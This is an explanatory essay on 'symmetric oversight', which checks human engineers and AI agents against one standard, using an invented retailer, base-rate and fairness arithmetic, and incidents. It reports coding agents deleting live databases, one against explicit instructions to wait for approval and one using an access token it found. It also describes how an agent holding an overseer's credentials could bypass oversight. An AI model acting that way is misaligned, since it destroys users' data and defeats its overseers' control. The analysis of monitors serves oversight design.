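# Oversight that checks human operators and AI systems against one standard

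## What it means to check people and machines against one standard

Symmetric oversight means that one independent checker applies one written standard to an action, whether a person or an AI system took it. In the usual form of AI oversight, people, or software acting on their behalf, watch what an AI system does and step in when something goes wrong. That scrutiny mostly leaves out the people who run the system. Managers, auditors or colleagues may check them, but by other rules and at other times.

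The alternative has become practical to discuss because AI systems now take actions as well as answer questions. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by using tools such as a terminal, a browser or email. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes agents as pursuing complex goals over time with only limited or intermittent human oversight. An agent that holds an employee's password can do much of what the employee can do, including causing damage. In computer security, NIST, the US standards agency, already defines a system user as an individual or a process acting on an individual's behalf.

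### The parts of an oversight scheme

Any oversight scheme has an actor, which may be a person, an AI system or the two working together, and an action that the actor takes or proposes. A checker, which may be a person, team or program, compares the action with a standard, the written rule or criterion that determines whether the action passes. The checker also needs some power to block or correct actions, because otherwise the scheme does little more than produce records.

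Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, draw a similar map with two layers. An AI system and its users do the work in the task layer, and other people monitor that work and intervene from the oversight layer. In one of their examples, a hospital's AI tool marks suspect regions on a head scan, a clinician makes the diagnosis and a senior radiologist audits the decisions. The clinician and the AI tool are both in the task layer, so the senior radiologist could in principle judge both. However, the paper defines oversight more narrowly, as a human activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system.

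Many checkers are now programs called monitors, often language models themselves, which read records of actions and flag suspicious ones. Like a human checker, a monitor can miss a harmful action or raise a false alarm by flagging a harmless one. For given error rates, the chance that a flag is right depends on the base rate, the share of an actor's actions that are harmful before any check. Suppose a monitor flags 90 per cent of harmful changes and 2 per cent of harmless ones (the figures are invented). If 10 out of 10,000 changes are harmful, it catches nine, misses one and raises about 200 false alarms, so roughly one flag in 23 is right. If 100 are harmful, nearly one flag in three is right, but the monitor misses ten harmful changes.

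Those rates depend on what the checker can see. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection problem, in which overseers collect cues until they have enough evidence to intervene, and do worse when the cues are hidden, late or scattered across several systems.

A gate is a check that an action must pass before it takes effect, and a review is a check that comes afterwards. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues for confirmation before high-impact actions, because reviewing an irreversible action afterwards is of limited use. An organisation that finds gates slow will be tempted to check less, so the paper proposes holding only the steps that depend on the disputed action and letting the agent continue with the rest.

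Instructing an AI agent to wait for approval does not block it from acting. In July 2025, Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune that a Replit coding agent had deleted a live database during a code freeze, despite explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. The agent evidently still had working access to the database.

### One change, proposed on two days

Suppose an engineer at an online retailer proposes a script to remove duplicate accounts from the live customer database. The script treats any two accounts with the same postal address as one customer, so it would delete accounts belonging to different people who share a household. The next day, an AI agent given the same task proposes an identical script. The company's written standard requires that a trial run on a copy of the database delete only true duplicates, and that someone have successfully restored a backup within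 the past day. Both proposals fail the first requirement because the trial run deletes accounts that aren't duplicates.

If the company has no check, the script runs on whichever day it arrives and customer records disappear. A person caused a similar loss at the software company GitLab. According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), an engineer trying to repair a standby copy of the database wiped the live one by mistake. The engineer noticed within a second or two, but about 300 GB was already gone. The regular backups did not exist because the backup program was the wrong version. Nobody had noticed because the mail server had rejected the program's error messages and nobody was responsible for testing the procedure. GitLab recovered from a snapshot that an engineer happened to have taken six hours earlier, but still lost roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments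 and 700 user accounts. A rule like the imaginary company's second clause would have exposed the missing backups beforehand, though it would not have prevented the engineer's mistake.

Suppose a human must now approve the agent's changes. This is AI-only oversight, which checks the AI system's actions but not those of the people who run it. Tuesday's script needs approval, while Monday's goes through without it. If the approver is the engineer from Monday, she sees her own reasoning again on Tuesday and may well accept it.

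In the reverse arrangement, an AI monitor reviews the engineer and nobody reviews the agent. The monitor may stop the engineer's script on Monday, but the agent's script still runs on Tuesday. Few companies would choose this arrangement, but one could end up with it by keeping an automated review tool for its staff and giving a new agent a direct login.

Finally, suppose both scripts go to one checker who wrote neither. The trial run shows whole households merged into single accounts, and the checker blocks the script on both days. This depends on the checker looking at the trial run properly. A checker who also believes that one address means one customer will pass the script both times.

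### Three conditions

Symmetric oversight requires the same checker, the same standard and the same consequence for the action. A scheme can easily meet one of these requirements and fail another. If a single team reviews everything but waives the trial run for senior engineers, the standard differs. If everyone needs a trial run, but a colleague verifies the engineer's and a monitor verifies the agent's, the checkers differ and will probably miss different things. If one reviewer applies one rule to all changes, but a flag on the engineer's script is only recorded while a flag on the agent's script stops it, the consequence differs.

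The consequence that must match is the one for the action, so the same script must get the same answer whether it comes from the engineer or the agent. The scheme can still be symmetric if the consequences for the two of them differ. The engineer may have an awkward talk with her manager, for example, while the agent may lose its login.

The same action can have different consequences depending on how it is carried out. In April 2026 a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, a platform for rental businesses. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a register of AI incidents, reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. Railway, the company hosting the database, later recovered the data. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails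 fix that*, reports that the agent found an access token on a user's machine and used it to send a delete command to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give commands. The deletion ran immediately, with no option to undo it. Anyone who deleted the same data through Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to reverse it.

Strictly, the difference depended on the route, not the actor. An engineer's script sent through the API would have met the same instant deletion. The API did have an actor-blind check, meaning one that uses no information about who acted, and a valid token was enough to pass it. But a valid token is no evidence that anyone wants the data gone, so the check treated everyone alike without protecting anyone from an unwanted deletion. Since people tend to click while agents tend to use the API, the rule about routes worked rather like a rule about actors.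 Railway has since given API deletions the same 48 hours. *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) describes the danger as "a runaway script or an overeager agent", which covers human mistakes too.

Abdelwahab argues that agents need special care because their reading of a task can drift, they may not grasp that a business depends on one database, and they tend to carry on after a mistake where a person would stop and ask for help. GitLab's outage only partly fits this account. The engineer did stop and the team asked for help, but the engineer had also confused the live server with its standby, which is close to the kind of confusion Abdelwahab attributes to agents. Two incidents, one involving only a person and the other only a machine, are too few to show which errs more often. They are evidence that both can do similar damage, but not that a shared check would have prevented it, since neither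 company had one.

The remedies, at least, look alike. GitLab focused on recovery rather than forbidding engineers certain commands, and Railway delayed the point at which an action becomes irreversible. Both remedies protect the data without anyone having to decide which actor deserves more trust.

### Arrangements that look similar

In mutual monitoring, the engineer and the agent check each other, with no third party. This covers both of their scripts, whereas AI-only oversight would cover only the agent's. But the two may well disagree about what counts as a duplicate, and one may be able to switch the other off. Mutual monitoring also provides no independent check on the script they write together on Wednesday, because both have already agreed to it. A separate checker can treat the pair as one actor and review their script like any other.

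Having a human in the loop is different from checking people and machines against one standard. The person approves what the machine proposes, and that approval has consequences, but ordinarily nobody checks it against a standard. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) lists "human in the loop" with "human on the loop" and "human in command" as traditional models, which set the points at which people take part in a technical process. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the means to prevent harm, and so create an illusion of control. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* also says that oversight "functions in both directions", but the phrase refers to how human choices shape what AI systems learn, not to checking the humans.

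An existing security rule, the NIST control reproduced in myctrl.tools' *CM-5(4) Dual Authorization*, comes closer. It lets selected changes go ahead only if two qualified individuals approve and implement them. Because the rule applies to the change, Monday's engineer cannot push her script through alone, however senior she is. But its wording assumes human actors. Both individuals are accountable for the change, and Tuesday's agent could hardly serve as either one. The guidance also suggests rotating the duty among people to reduce the risk of collusion. A scheme with one permanent checker would need a different precaution.

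### The law usually runs one way

Laws on AI oversight generally require people to check machines, not the reverse. For example, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers (the companies that supply a high-risk AI system) to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, and halt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

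The article also addresses failures by overseers. It requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output, but it does not require anyone to check whether they do. Its closest provision covers remote biometric identification. The deployer (the organisation using the system) may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, but these people are still checking the machine's output. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

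Gardhouse and colleagues find the duty weaker than it looks, even as a check on AI systems. Providers must build in oversight measures or specify them for deployers, but the Act does not clearly require deployers to implement the specified measures. Shutdowns and rollbacks may also work badly for agents. Someone has to foresee which events should trigger a shutdown, and a rollback needs a safe earlier state, which may not be available after an irreversible action.

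None of this applies yet. Under the amended *Article 113*, which sets the Act's timetable, Article 14 takes effect on 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in listed areas of use and on 2 August 2028 for those in products under EU safety legislation. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of the listed areas. An agent that tidies a shop's customer list would probably fall outside them, in which case Article 14 would not cover Tuesday's script, just as it does not cover Monday's. An AI law has no particular reason to regulate engineers, and other laws may well cover what they do to customer data. But that still leaves two sets of rules, and nobody is responsible for comparing the two scripts.

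A common checker would close the gap that lets Monday's script through. But it would also miss the same kinds of problems in the engineer's changes and the agent's, so it is an open question whether checking both sides removes blind spots or only moves them.

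## What oversight aimed only at the AI can miss

Oversight aimed only at the AI is designed to catch damage that an agent does without being asked. It can miss the harm people cause when they do damage directly, give agents careless or malicious instructions, or approve an agent's work without reading it. It can also miss cases where a person and an agent each take a step that looks harmless, but the two steps together cause a loss. Checking only the AI may also shift the source of harm to human actions, which nobody is checking, and it leaves the organisation with no human error rate to compare with the AI's.

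Even if all of this is true, organisations already have ways of checking their staff, so a common checker is worth having only if it does better than those controls combined with a separate check on the AI.

### A hundred harmful changes

Suppose the online retailer would suffer 100 harmful changes a year if it checked nothing. (The numbers are invented.) People make 40 of them by hand. An AI agent makes another 35 because somebody gave it bad instructions, and 25 on its own initiative. The company's checker catches 80 per cent of the harmful changes it examines, whether a person or the agent made them.

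If the checker looks only for departures from the user's intent, it can catch only the 25 changes that the agent made on its own initiative, and it catches 20 of those. It misses harm from an agent that faithfully carries out a bad instruction, because that agent is doing what its user intended. If the checker compares everything the agent does with a written rule, it examines 60 harmful changes and catches 48. If it also examines what people type, it catches 80.

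Going from 20 to 48 doesn't require checking people. A company that monitors its agents only for disobedience could get nearly half of the possible improvement by asking a different question about the same agents, which is probably easier than persuading its engineers to accept a monitor. The other 32 depend on assuming that people type 40 of the harmful changes. If they typed five, checking them would add only four.

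The 80 per cent catch rate is also an assumption, and a checker with more to read may read less carefully. But the rate could fall to 48 per cent across all changes before the company did worse than with a full-strength check on the agent alone.

### People who act and people who instruct

GitLab lost its data through a person's mistake, which a monitor that read only an AI agent's commands would have missed. But most companies check their staff in some ways, such as limiting who can log in to which system, keeping records of commands and having colleagues review one another's changes.

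Suppose the retailer's existing controls already catch 60 per cent of the harmful changes that people type, or 24 out of 40. Together with the rule-based check on the agent, they catch 72. Replacing the staff controls with the common checker raises the total to 80, a gain of eight rather than 32. The gain disappears if the staff controls catch 80 per cent, and if they catch 90 per cent, the replacement lowers the total. The company could also keep both, and would then catch more than with either alone, as long as the common checker doesn't miss the same changes as the old controls.

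So a lot depends on how good the existing controls are, and they failed in the case of the XZ Utils backdoor. XZ Utils is a set of free compression tools that many versions of the Linux operating system include. In March 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, was investigating slow logins on a test machine when he found that recent releases contained a backdoor, a hidden means of access for whoever had planted it. It came from a contributor using the name Jia Tan, who had done useful work on the project for more than two years and had become one of its maintainers, the people who accept changes and issue releases. Other accounts, possibly run by the same people, had pressed the overstretched original maintainer to share control. Freund found the backdoor before most Linux systems in everyday use had adopted the affected releases.

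The project did have a control on humans, who had to earn trust before they could approve changes. It failed because the attacker patiently earned that trust and then needed nobody else's approval. Requiring the same scrutiny for maintainers' changes as for newcomers' would have removed that advantage. Reviewers might still have missed the backdoor, because its author had disguised it to pass review and the small volunteer project had hardly anyone available to review changes.

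The known facts of the case involve only people. They support the claim that trusted people are a source of harm, and they count against any standard that relaxes as trust grows. They don't show that the same checker should oversee both people and AI systems, because an ordinary rule requiring a second human reviewer would have addressed the same weakness.

The 35 changes that begin with bad instructions are harder to assign to either the person or the agent alone. A rule-based check on the agent catches 28 of them. Such a check works when the fault shows in the agent's action, but less well when the action is acceptable only because of something the person has said. For example, the retailer's standard requires that someone have restored a backup within the past day. If the engineer falsely tells the agent that she has done this, the agent will report that the requirement is met, and a checker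 that relies on that report will pass the change. To catch the problem, the checker has to check the engineer's claim against the backup records.

This check on people covers only what they tell an agent in support of a particular change, and it is not a reason to monitor everything else they do at work.

### Overseers who approve without looking

Under AI-only oversight, the person who approves the agent's changes is the main defence. Suppose she is the checker from the invented example, who catches 80 per cent of the harmful changes she examines, but she has time to examine only half of the agent's changes and approves the rest unread. If the harmful changes are spread evenly between the two halves, she catches 24 of them instead of 48. In both cases, the company's records show an approval beside every change that went through.

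Overwork is one cause of mistakes by human overseers. In *Green*, a University of Michigan news item (Hindi, 2025), Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, says that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule. Automation bias is another cause, and it can affect even people who take the time. They may overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission) or follow the machine's advice despite other evidence that it is wrong (an error of commission).

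Human operators may also lose the skill to oversee an AI system. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues, without measuring the trend, that people maintain this skill through practice, and that the AI system now does the work that gave them that practice. If so, an approver who once wrote database scripts herself will gradually become worse at judging the agent's.

Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concludes that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them. The policies can then make matters worse by giving officials and the public a false sense of security about faulty algorithms, and by shifting blame for failures from the agencies and vendors that chose the system to front-line staff.

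Green wants an agency to justify its use of an algorithm before adopting it, with evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works, and to submit that justification to public review. This is different from checking the overseers. For the retailer, Green's proposal would mean testing whether its engineers can spot a bad script before relying on them to approve scripts. If the test showed that they couldn't, monitoring their approvals would add little, and the company would do better to redesign the process. *Automation bias in the AI Act* makes a compatible point about the European law, which concentrates on the providers of AI systems. The paper finds that the Act does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias.

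People can also make the opposite mistake and reject a machine's advice when it is right, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion. A check only for careless approvals would miss this and might encourage it, because an overseer who is held responsible only for what she approves is safest refusing everything.

The legal scholar Johann Laux comes closer to symmetric oversight with what he calls "institutionalised distrust". He borrows the idea from democratic theory, in which citizens can reasonably trust a government because its institutions are designed to guard against incompetent or self-interested officials. For AI, this means designing oversight on the assumption that overseers may lack skill or have the wrong incentives. Laux separates the people who take part in a decision from those who review it afterwards, and proposes that the reviewers check the participants. His other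 proposals include rotating auditors, so that they don't grow too close to the companies they audit, and giving some decisions to groups. He acknowledges that rotation deprives auditors of experience and that groups can amplify their members' errors as well as correct them.

This supports the premise that somebody should check the overseer, but it leaves open whether the same standard should apply to the overseer and the machine. Laux is also mainly concerned with public institutions.

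Besides making honest mistakes, a human overseer can be the target of an attack. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) examines this risk through threat modelling, a standard method in which security staff map a system and work out how an attacker could abuse each part. Several of its authors work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. The paper starts from four requirements for effective oversight: the overseer must understand the AI system, have the power to intervene, control her own actions and have the right intentions. An attacker can target any of them. Bribery corrupts her intentions and coercion takes away her control. Someone who steals her login can act in her name, and the system will record the actions as hers. Ditz and colleagues add that an AI agent with access to her credentials could do the same and so bypass oversight altogether.

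The analysis is conceptual and identifies ways oversight could fail, without estimating how often any of them happens. Of the countermeasures, training and encryption don't involve judging anyone's actions, but intrusion detection, which monitors computers and networks for signs of attack, can already pick up suspicious activity by a person or a program.

The same reasoning applies to the shared checker that symmetric oversight would create. If one team or program decides what both people and agents may do, an attacker who corrupts it can get harmful changes through on both sides. With separate checkers, the attacker would have to corrupt both. Dividing the shared checker's powers or auditing its decisions would reduce the danger, but would sacrifice some of the simplicity that makes a single checker attractive.

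### Steps that look harmless on their own

Suppose the engineer uses a routine request to widen the agent's database access for a one-off job, then forgets to narrow it again. A week later the agent runs its weekly clean-up task, which used to reach only a test copy and now reaches the live customer records. A monitor that compares the agent's commands with last week's will find no difference.

A single checker for people and AI agents wouldn't necessarily do better. If it judged each action separately, it would approve both the change in access and the later task. It would have to connect the two to detect the danger, and two separate teams could also do that if they shared their records. Chains of actions like this are therefore a stronger argument for combining the records of people and agents than for having one checker oversee both.

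The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026 was a chain of this sort, with an attacker behind it. *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026), in The Record, reported that the FBI and the US Secret Service blamed the North Korean hacking group TraderTraitor for stealing more than $6.3 billion. North Korea has denied it.

Binance's first official account, the *Security Incident Update* published the day after the theft, mentioned only the human side, saying that the incident might involve an engineer's compromised laptop. The company published a fuller report on 3 November. Constantin (2026) summarises it in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, describing a five-month campaign. In June the attackers compromised the computer of an engineer on the exchange's wallet team. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset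 his credentials, but the attackers had already learned about his duties and colleagues. In September they used a sham recruitment process to deceive another engineer who was looking for a new job. On 20 October they used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to empty wallets.

The case fits several of the premises. Staff made mistakes that no AI monitor would have seen, and the attackers combined access gained from people with a tool meant to help them. The case also shows the limits of relying on existing human controls. Binance's controls worked in June, when the company found the infection and dealt with it, but the campaign continued through somebody else.

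It is less clear that symmetric oversight would have stopped the theft. A good monitor on the AI tool alone might have stopped it on 20 October, with nine days to spare. A check on staff alone might have stopped it earlier, but the engineers were victims of the deception, so a checker looking for employees who break the rules would have been looking for the wrong thing.

A check on the transfers themselves seems more promising than either. By the last step, very large sums were leaving within minutes, and it mattered little whether a person, a program or an intruder using a person's credentials had sent the command. A rule that held unusually large transfers until someone confirmed them by a separate route would have applied to all three, provided that the attackers hadn't captured the confirmation too. A review afterwards was a poor substitute. By 3 November, according to Constantin, Binance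 and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, less than half of what was taken.

Binance has since rebuilt systems and withdrawn credentials belonging to the affected engineers, according to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Binance* adds that the company is investing more in AI-enabled detection. Such detection could cover both staff and AI tools, but it would be symmetric only if the same activity by either led to the same response.

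### Harm that moves to the unwatched side

People may change how they work once the checker is in place, a possibility the invented example has so far left out. An engineer whose agent keeps getting blocked can copy the agent's script and run it under her own login. She may simply be in a hurry, but someone who means harm has a stronger reason to do the same.

Suppose people type ten of the harmful changes that the agent previously made because of bad instructions. People and the agent now each make 50 of the 100 harmful changes. The table shows how many of the 100 are caught, again using invented figures.

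| What the checker examines | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| Only the agent's departures from its user's intent | 20 | 20 |
| Everything the agent does | 48 | 40 |
| Everything the agent and people do | 80 | 80 |

A company that checks only the agent might not notice that the number of harmful changes getting through each year has risen from 52 to 60. Its monitor now catches 40 harmful changes a year, down from 48, which could make the agent appear to have become safer.

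The ten is only a guess, and it would take evidence to know how much harm would really move. Nobody deliberately reroutes an accident. If the agent misreads a task and the checker blocks the result, the engineer may well see the problem and correct it. Some harmful changes are also practical only for an agent, because they involve thousands of small edits that nobody would make by hand. If the check causes people to abandon ten harmful changes instead of moving them, AI-only oversight prevents more than a reader would infer from the 48.

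Checking both sides doesn't end evasion either. People can use a contractor's account or another route that the common checker doesn't cover. If ten of the 100 harmful changes go through such a route, the common checker catches 72 instead of 80. That is still well above 40, but the advantage depends on covering most of the routes that matter, and covering each additional route costs money and intrudes on someone.

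The Binance attackers approached a second engineer after the company had cleaned up after the first, and later they used the AI tool. This shift makes the premise plausible for deliberate attacks, since a determined thief would be expected to behave this way. It doesn't show that a check on one side caused the shift, because the attackers may have planned to approach several people from the start. It also provides little evidence about everyday mistakes, which probably account for far more of the harmful changes at an ordinary company.

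### An error rate with nothing beside it

Suppose the retailer makes 10,000 changes a year, of which people type 6,000 and the agent makes 4,000. If oversight covers only the AI, the monitor will record 48 harmful changes by the agent and none by people, because nobody checks what people type. A manager who relied on those records would conclude that the agent made every harmful change.

A common checker would find 32 harmful changes among the 6,000 that people typed (about 0.5 per cent) and 48 among the agent's 4,000 (1.2 per cent). The agent still looks worse, but 28 of its 48 harmful changes followed from bad instructions. The other 20 are 0.5 per cent of its changes, roughly the same as the human rate. The company would learn that it could do more good by improving the instructions its staff give than by buying a better agent, which it couldn't have learned from the 1.2 per cent figure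 alone.

The company could get a human baseline without checking everyone permanently by having someone examine a sample of human changes once a year. But harmful changes are rare. With 40 harmful changes among 6,000, a random sample of 600 would contain four on average, and might easily contain one or eight by chance. A useful sample would have to be large, though still smaller and less intrusive than a permanent check.

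Even an accurate baseline can mislead if people and the agent do different work. If people keep the difficult changes for themselves and give the agent the routine ones, equal error rates would mean that the agent was doing worse. In an error rate, a misspelled customer name also counts the same as a deleted database. And an agent with the same error rate as a person can do far more damage if it works a hundred times as fast. For a change that could destroy the business, the retailer needs to know whether the risk is acceptable, and it isn't acceptable just because the retailer's engineers are equally dangerous.

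A direct test of symmetric oversight would need to compare it with what companies are most likely to have, a monitor for agents alongside the usual controls on staff. Researchers could give both arrangements the same mixture of human and AI changes, with known faults planted in it, and the same total checking time, and count the misses and false alarms. They could also let participants choose whether to submit work themselves or through an agent, to see whether harm moved from one route to the other. Green's survey and the threat model by Ditz and colleagues address different questions, and incidents such as XZ Utils and Binance have no comparison group. The retailer's figures show only how such a test might turn out. If the usual staff controls catch as much as the common checker would, the case for the common checker depends on what it adds where people and agents work together.

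## Same rule, same threshold or same risk: what "one standard" can mean

A company that wants to hold people and AI agents to one standard has to decide what should be equal. The online retailer could give both the same written rule, such as requiring that a trial run delete only true duplicates. It could use the same alarm threshold, so that its monitor flags any action whose suspicion score passes a fixed level. It could aim for the same miss rate, letting through the same share of each side's harmful actions. Or it could aim for the same remaining risk, so that the expected harm from people and from agents is equal after checking.

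A written rule is easiest to apply to both people and AI systems when it concerns outcomes, such as whether the trial run deletes genuine customers. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that an outcome rule sets the same test for an AI decision as for a human one. But many professional rules require "reasonable care" or "best efforts", and a judge applies them by imagining what she would have done in the person's position. Reed and colleagues think judges cannot do that for an AI system. A standard requiring both engineers and agents to "take care with customer data" would mean something different for each.

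One suggested stopgap is to require an AI system to perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation, because human experts can judge that. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 similarly calls for principles under which authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

Such a test holds people and AI systems to the same risk rather than the same rule, so somebody has to decide which risk to measure. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) applies one to an AI system that helps to evaluate suppliers' bids for contracts. Pairs of human reviewers were inconsistent 3.0 per cent of the time on average, against 2.8 per cent for a human paired with the AI system, so the system met the paper's "no-worse-than" criterion. This measure misses cases where both reviewers make the same mistake.

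### One checker, two base rates

Suppose the retailer's monitor catches 90 per cent of harmful actions and falsely flags 1 per cent of harmless ones, whoever took them. One in 10,000 human actions is harmful, compared with one in 1,000 of the agent's. People take 1,000 actions a day and the agent takes 100,000. (All these figures are invented.)

| | People | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Actions a day | 1,000 | 100,000 |
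| Harmful actions a day | 0.1 | 100 |
| Misses a day | 0.01 | 10 |
| False alarms a day | 10 | 999 |
| Share of flags that are right | 0.9% | 8.3% |

The last row follows from the base rates. Out of a million human actions, the monitor flags 90 correctly and 9,999 wrongly. Out of a million agent actions, it flags 900 correctly and 9,990 wrongly. The threshold and miss rate are the same for both, but a flag on the agent is about nine times as likely to be correct. The agent also gets 1,000 times as many harmful actions past the monitor, because its base rate is ten times as high and it acts 100 times as often.

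The monitor would have to catch 99.99 per cent of the agent's harmful actions to reduce the number it misses to the human level of 0.01 a day. Equalising the risk per action would require a catch rate of only 99 per cent. Relaxing the check on people would not make the daily totals equal, because even with no checks people would cause only 0.1 harmful actions a day, a hundredth of the number the agent gets past the monitor. A company that took "same remaining risk" literally, and counted every harmful action as equally bad, would have little reason to check people at all.

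Here, the same threshold gives the same miss rate for people and agents only because the monitor is equally good at spotting harmful actions by either. If people's harmful actions left fewer traces, the monitor might catch only 60 per cent of them at that threshold. The company could get back to 90 per cent by lowering the threshold for people, but that would cause more false alarms about them. This conflict comes from the difference in how easy the actions are to detect, so it could arise even if people and agents took harmful actions at the same rate.

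### What the arithmetic rules out

A dispute about American criminal justice involved the same arithmetic. COMPAS is a tool that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that when the groups reoffend at different rates, a rating that means the same for both leads to the disparity ProPublica found. In the data she used, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended.

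Her argument rests on an identity that holds for any checker:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

Here p is the base rate. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless actions that the checker flags. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of harmful actions that it misses. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged actions that are harmful.

Reading the equation from right to left shows why it is true. The term 1−FNR is the number of correct flags per harmful action, and (1−PPV)/PPV is the number of false alarms per correct flag. Their product is the number of false alarms per harmful action. Multiplying that by p/(1−p), the number of harmful actions per harmless one, gives the number of false alarms per harmless action, which is the FPR. For the retailer's staff, 1/9,999 × 111.1 × 0.9 is 0.01, the 1 per cent assumed in the example. For the agent, 1/999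 × 11.1 × 0.9 is also 0.01.

Now suppose the engineers complain that flags on their work are nearly always wrong, and the company promises to make them as reliable as flags on the agent. If the monitor still has to catch 90 per cent of harmful actions, its false-alarm rate for people can be only 0.1 per cent, a tenth of the rate for the agent. If the company also insists on a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent for both people and the agent, then by the identity, the monitor would have to catch about 900 per cent of people's harmful actions, which is impossible. When base rates differ, a useful checker can't have equally reliable flags, equal miss rates and equal false-alarm rates unless it raises no false alarms.

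Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a related result for scores. Applied to the retailer, their first condition is that a score of 5 per cent means a 5 per cent chance of harm on each side. The other two are that harmless actions get the same average score whoever took them, and that harmful actions do too. A scoring method can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the base rates of harm are equal. The result applies to human scorers as well as algorithms, and to methods that ignore which group a case belongs to, so it also applies to an actor-blind check.

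Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a method which nearly meets the conditions must be close to one of those two exceptions. This approximate result is less restrictive for rare harms because it depends on the difference between base rates, and one in 1,000 differs from one in 10,000 by only 0.0009. The tenfold ratio between those rates still matters in Chouldechova's identity.

The retailer can still have a shared checker, as long as it doesn't promise every kind of equality at once. Its choice is also easier than a court's in one respect, because wrongful detention harms defendants in both groups, whereas a false alarm about an agent mainly wastes somebody's time. A false alarm about an engineer can also damage her reputation, so the retailer has a reason to accept more false alarms about the agent than about her.

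### The threshold that costs least

The company could also give up on equal rates and choose whatever threshold does the least damage overall. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, explain that any threshold produces errors because the two kinds of case look alike over part of their range. Raising the threshold therefore causes more misses, and lowering it causes more false alarms.

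Let L be the cost of a miss and K the cost of a false alarm. If the monitor flags every action with a score above t, the average cost per action is

cost(t) = p × L × FNR(t) + (1−p) × K × FPR(t)

Raising t slightly lets through the actions that score right at the threshold. Write h(t) for how common that score is among harmful actions, and g(t) for how common it is among harmless ones. The new misses add p × L × h(t) to the cost, while the avoided false alarms save (1−p) × K × g(t). Where the cost is lowest, the two amounts are equal, so

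h(t)/g(t) = (1−p)/p × K/L

provided that higher scores always point more strongly to harm. *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making* uses the same kind of condition to work out how animals should sort ambiguous stimuli to earn the most reward.

The left side of the equation measures how strongly a score indicates harm, and the right side depends on the base rate. Suppose a false alarm costs the retailer $20 of someone's time and a miss costs $2,000. To justify a flag, the evidence must be about 100 times as likely for a harmful action as for a harmless one if a person acted, but only about ten times as likely if the agent did. The monitor in the example flags 90 per cent of harmful actions and 1 per cent of harmless ones, a ratio of 90, which is well above the threshold for the agent but slightly below the one for a person.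 Per million human actions, acting on the flags would prevent $180,000 of damage and waste about $200,000 of time. If a miss cost $4,000, acting on the flags would be worthwhile for both.

In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues reach much the same rule for judges deciding whom to detain before trial. By their measure, the policy with the greatest net benefit detains every defendant whose probability of committing a violent crime exceeds a fixed level, which depends on the downsides of detention. For the retailer that level is K/(K+L), or about 1 per cent, for both people and the agent. When a person is flagged, the chance of harm is 0.9 per cent, just below that level. So the retailer would use a single threshold for the probability of harm, but different suspicion-score thresholds for people and the agent. Corbett-Davies and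 colleagues regard the single probability threshold as one important form of equal treatment, and show that equalising false-alarm rates would generally require different probability thresholds for different groups.

A monitor needs to know who acted only if that adds information about risk that the action itself doesn't provide. The agent's base rate may be higher only because it gets more of the risky work, such as changes to live databases. If those changes are just as dangerous when people make them, a monitor that looks at the type of change can ignore the actor without becoming less accurate. But if the agent's changes are more dangerous than human changes that look identical, the monitor will judge risk less accurately when it ignores the actor.

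The company can use the actor's base rate and still largely meet the requirement that the engineer's script and the agent's identical script get the same answer. To do this, it uses the suspicion score only to choose which actions to examine more closely, and applies the written rule to decide which of those pass. A trial run that deletes genuine customers is close to conclusive evidence against a script, whatever its author's base rate. The Linux kernel project does roughly this when it reviews all patches but keeps the option of extra scrutiny for AI-generated ones. Some inequality remains, because a bad script from the less closely watched side is more likely to go through without a trial run.

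It also needs the base rates. Oversight that covers only AI can't supply the rate for humans, and a newly installed agent has no record. A company would have to run the same check on humans and AI systems for a while before it could justify treating them differently.

### The dispute over double standards

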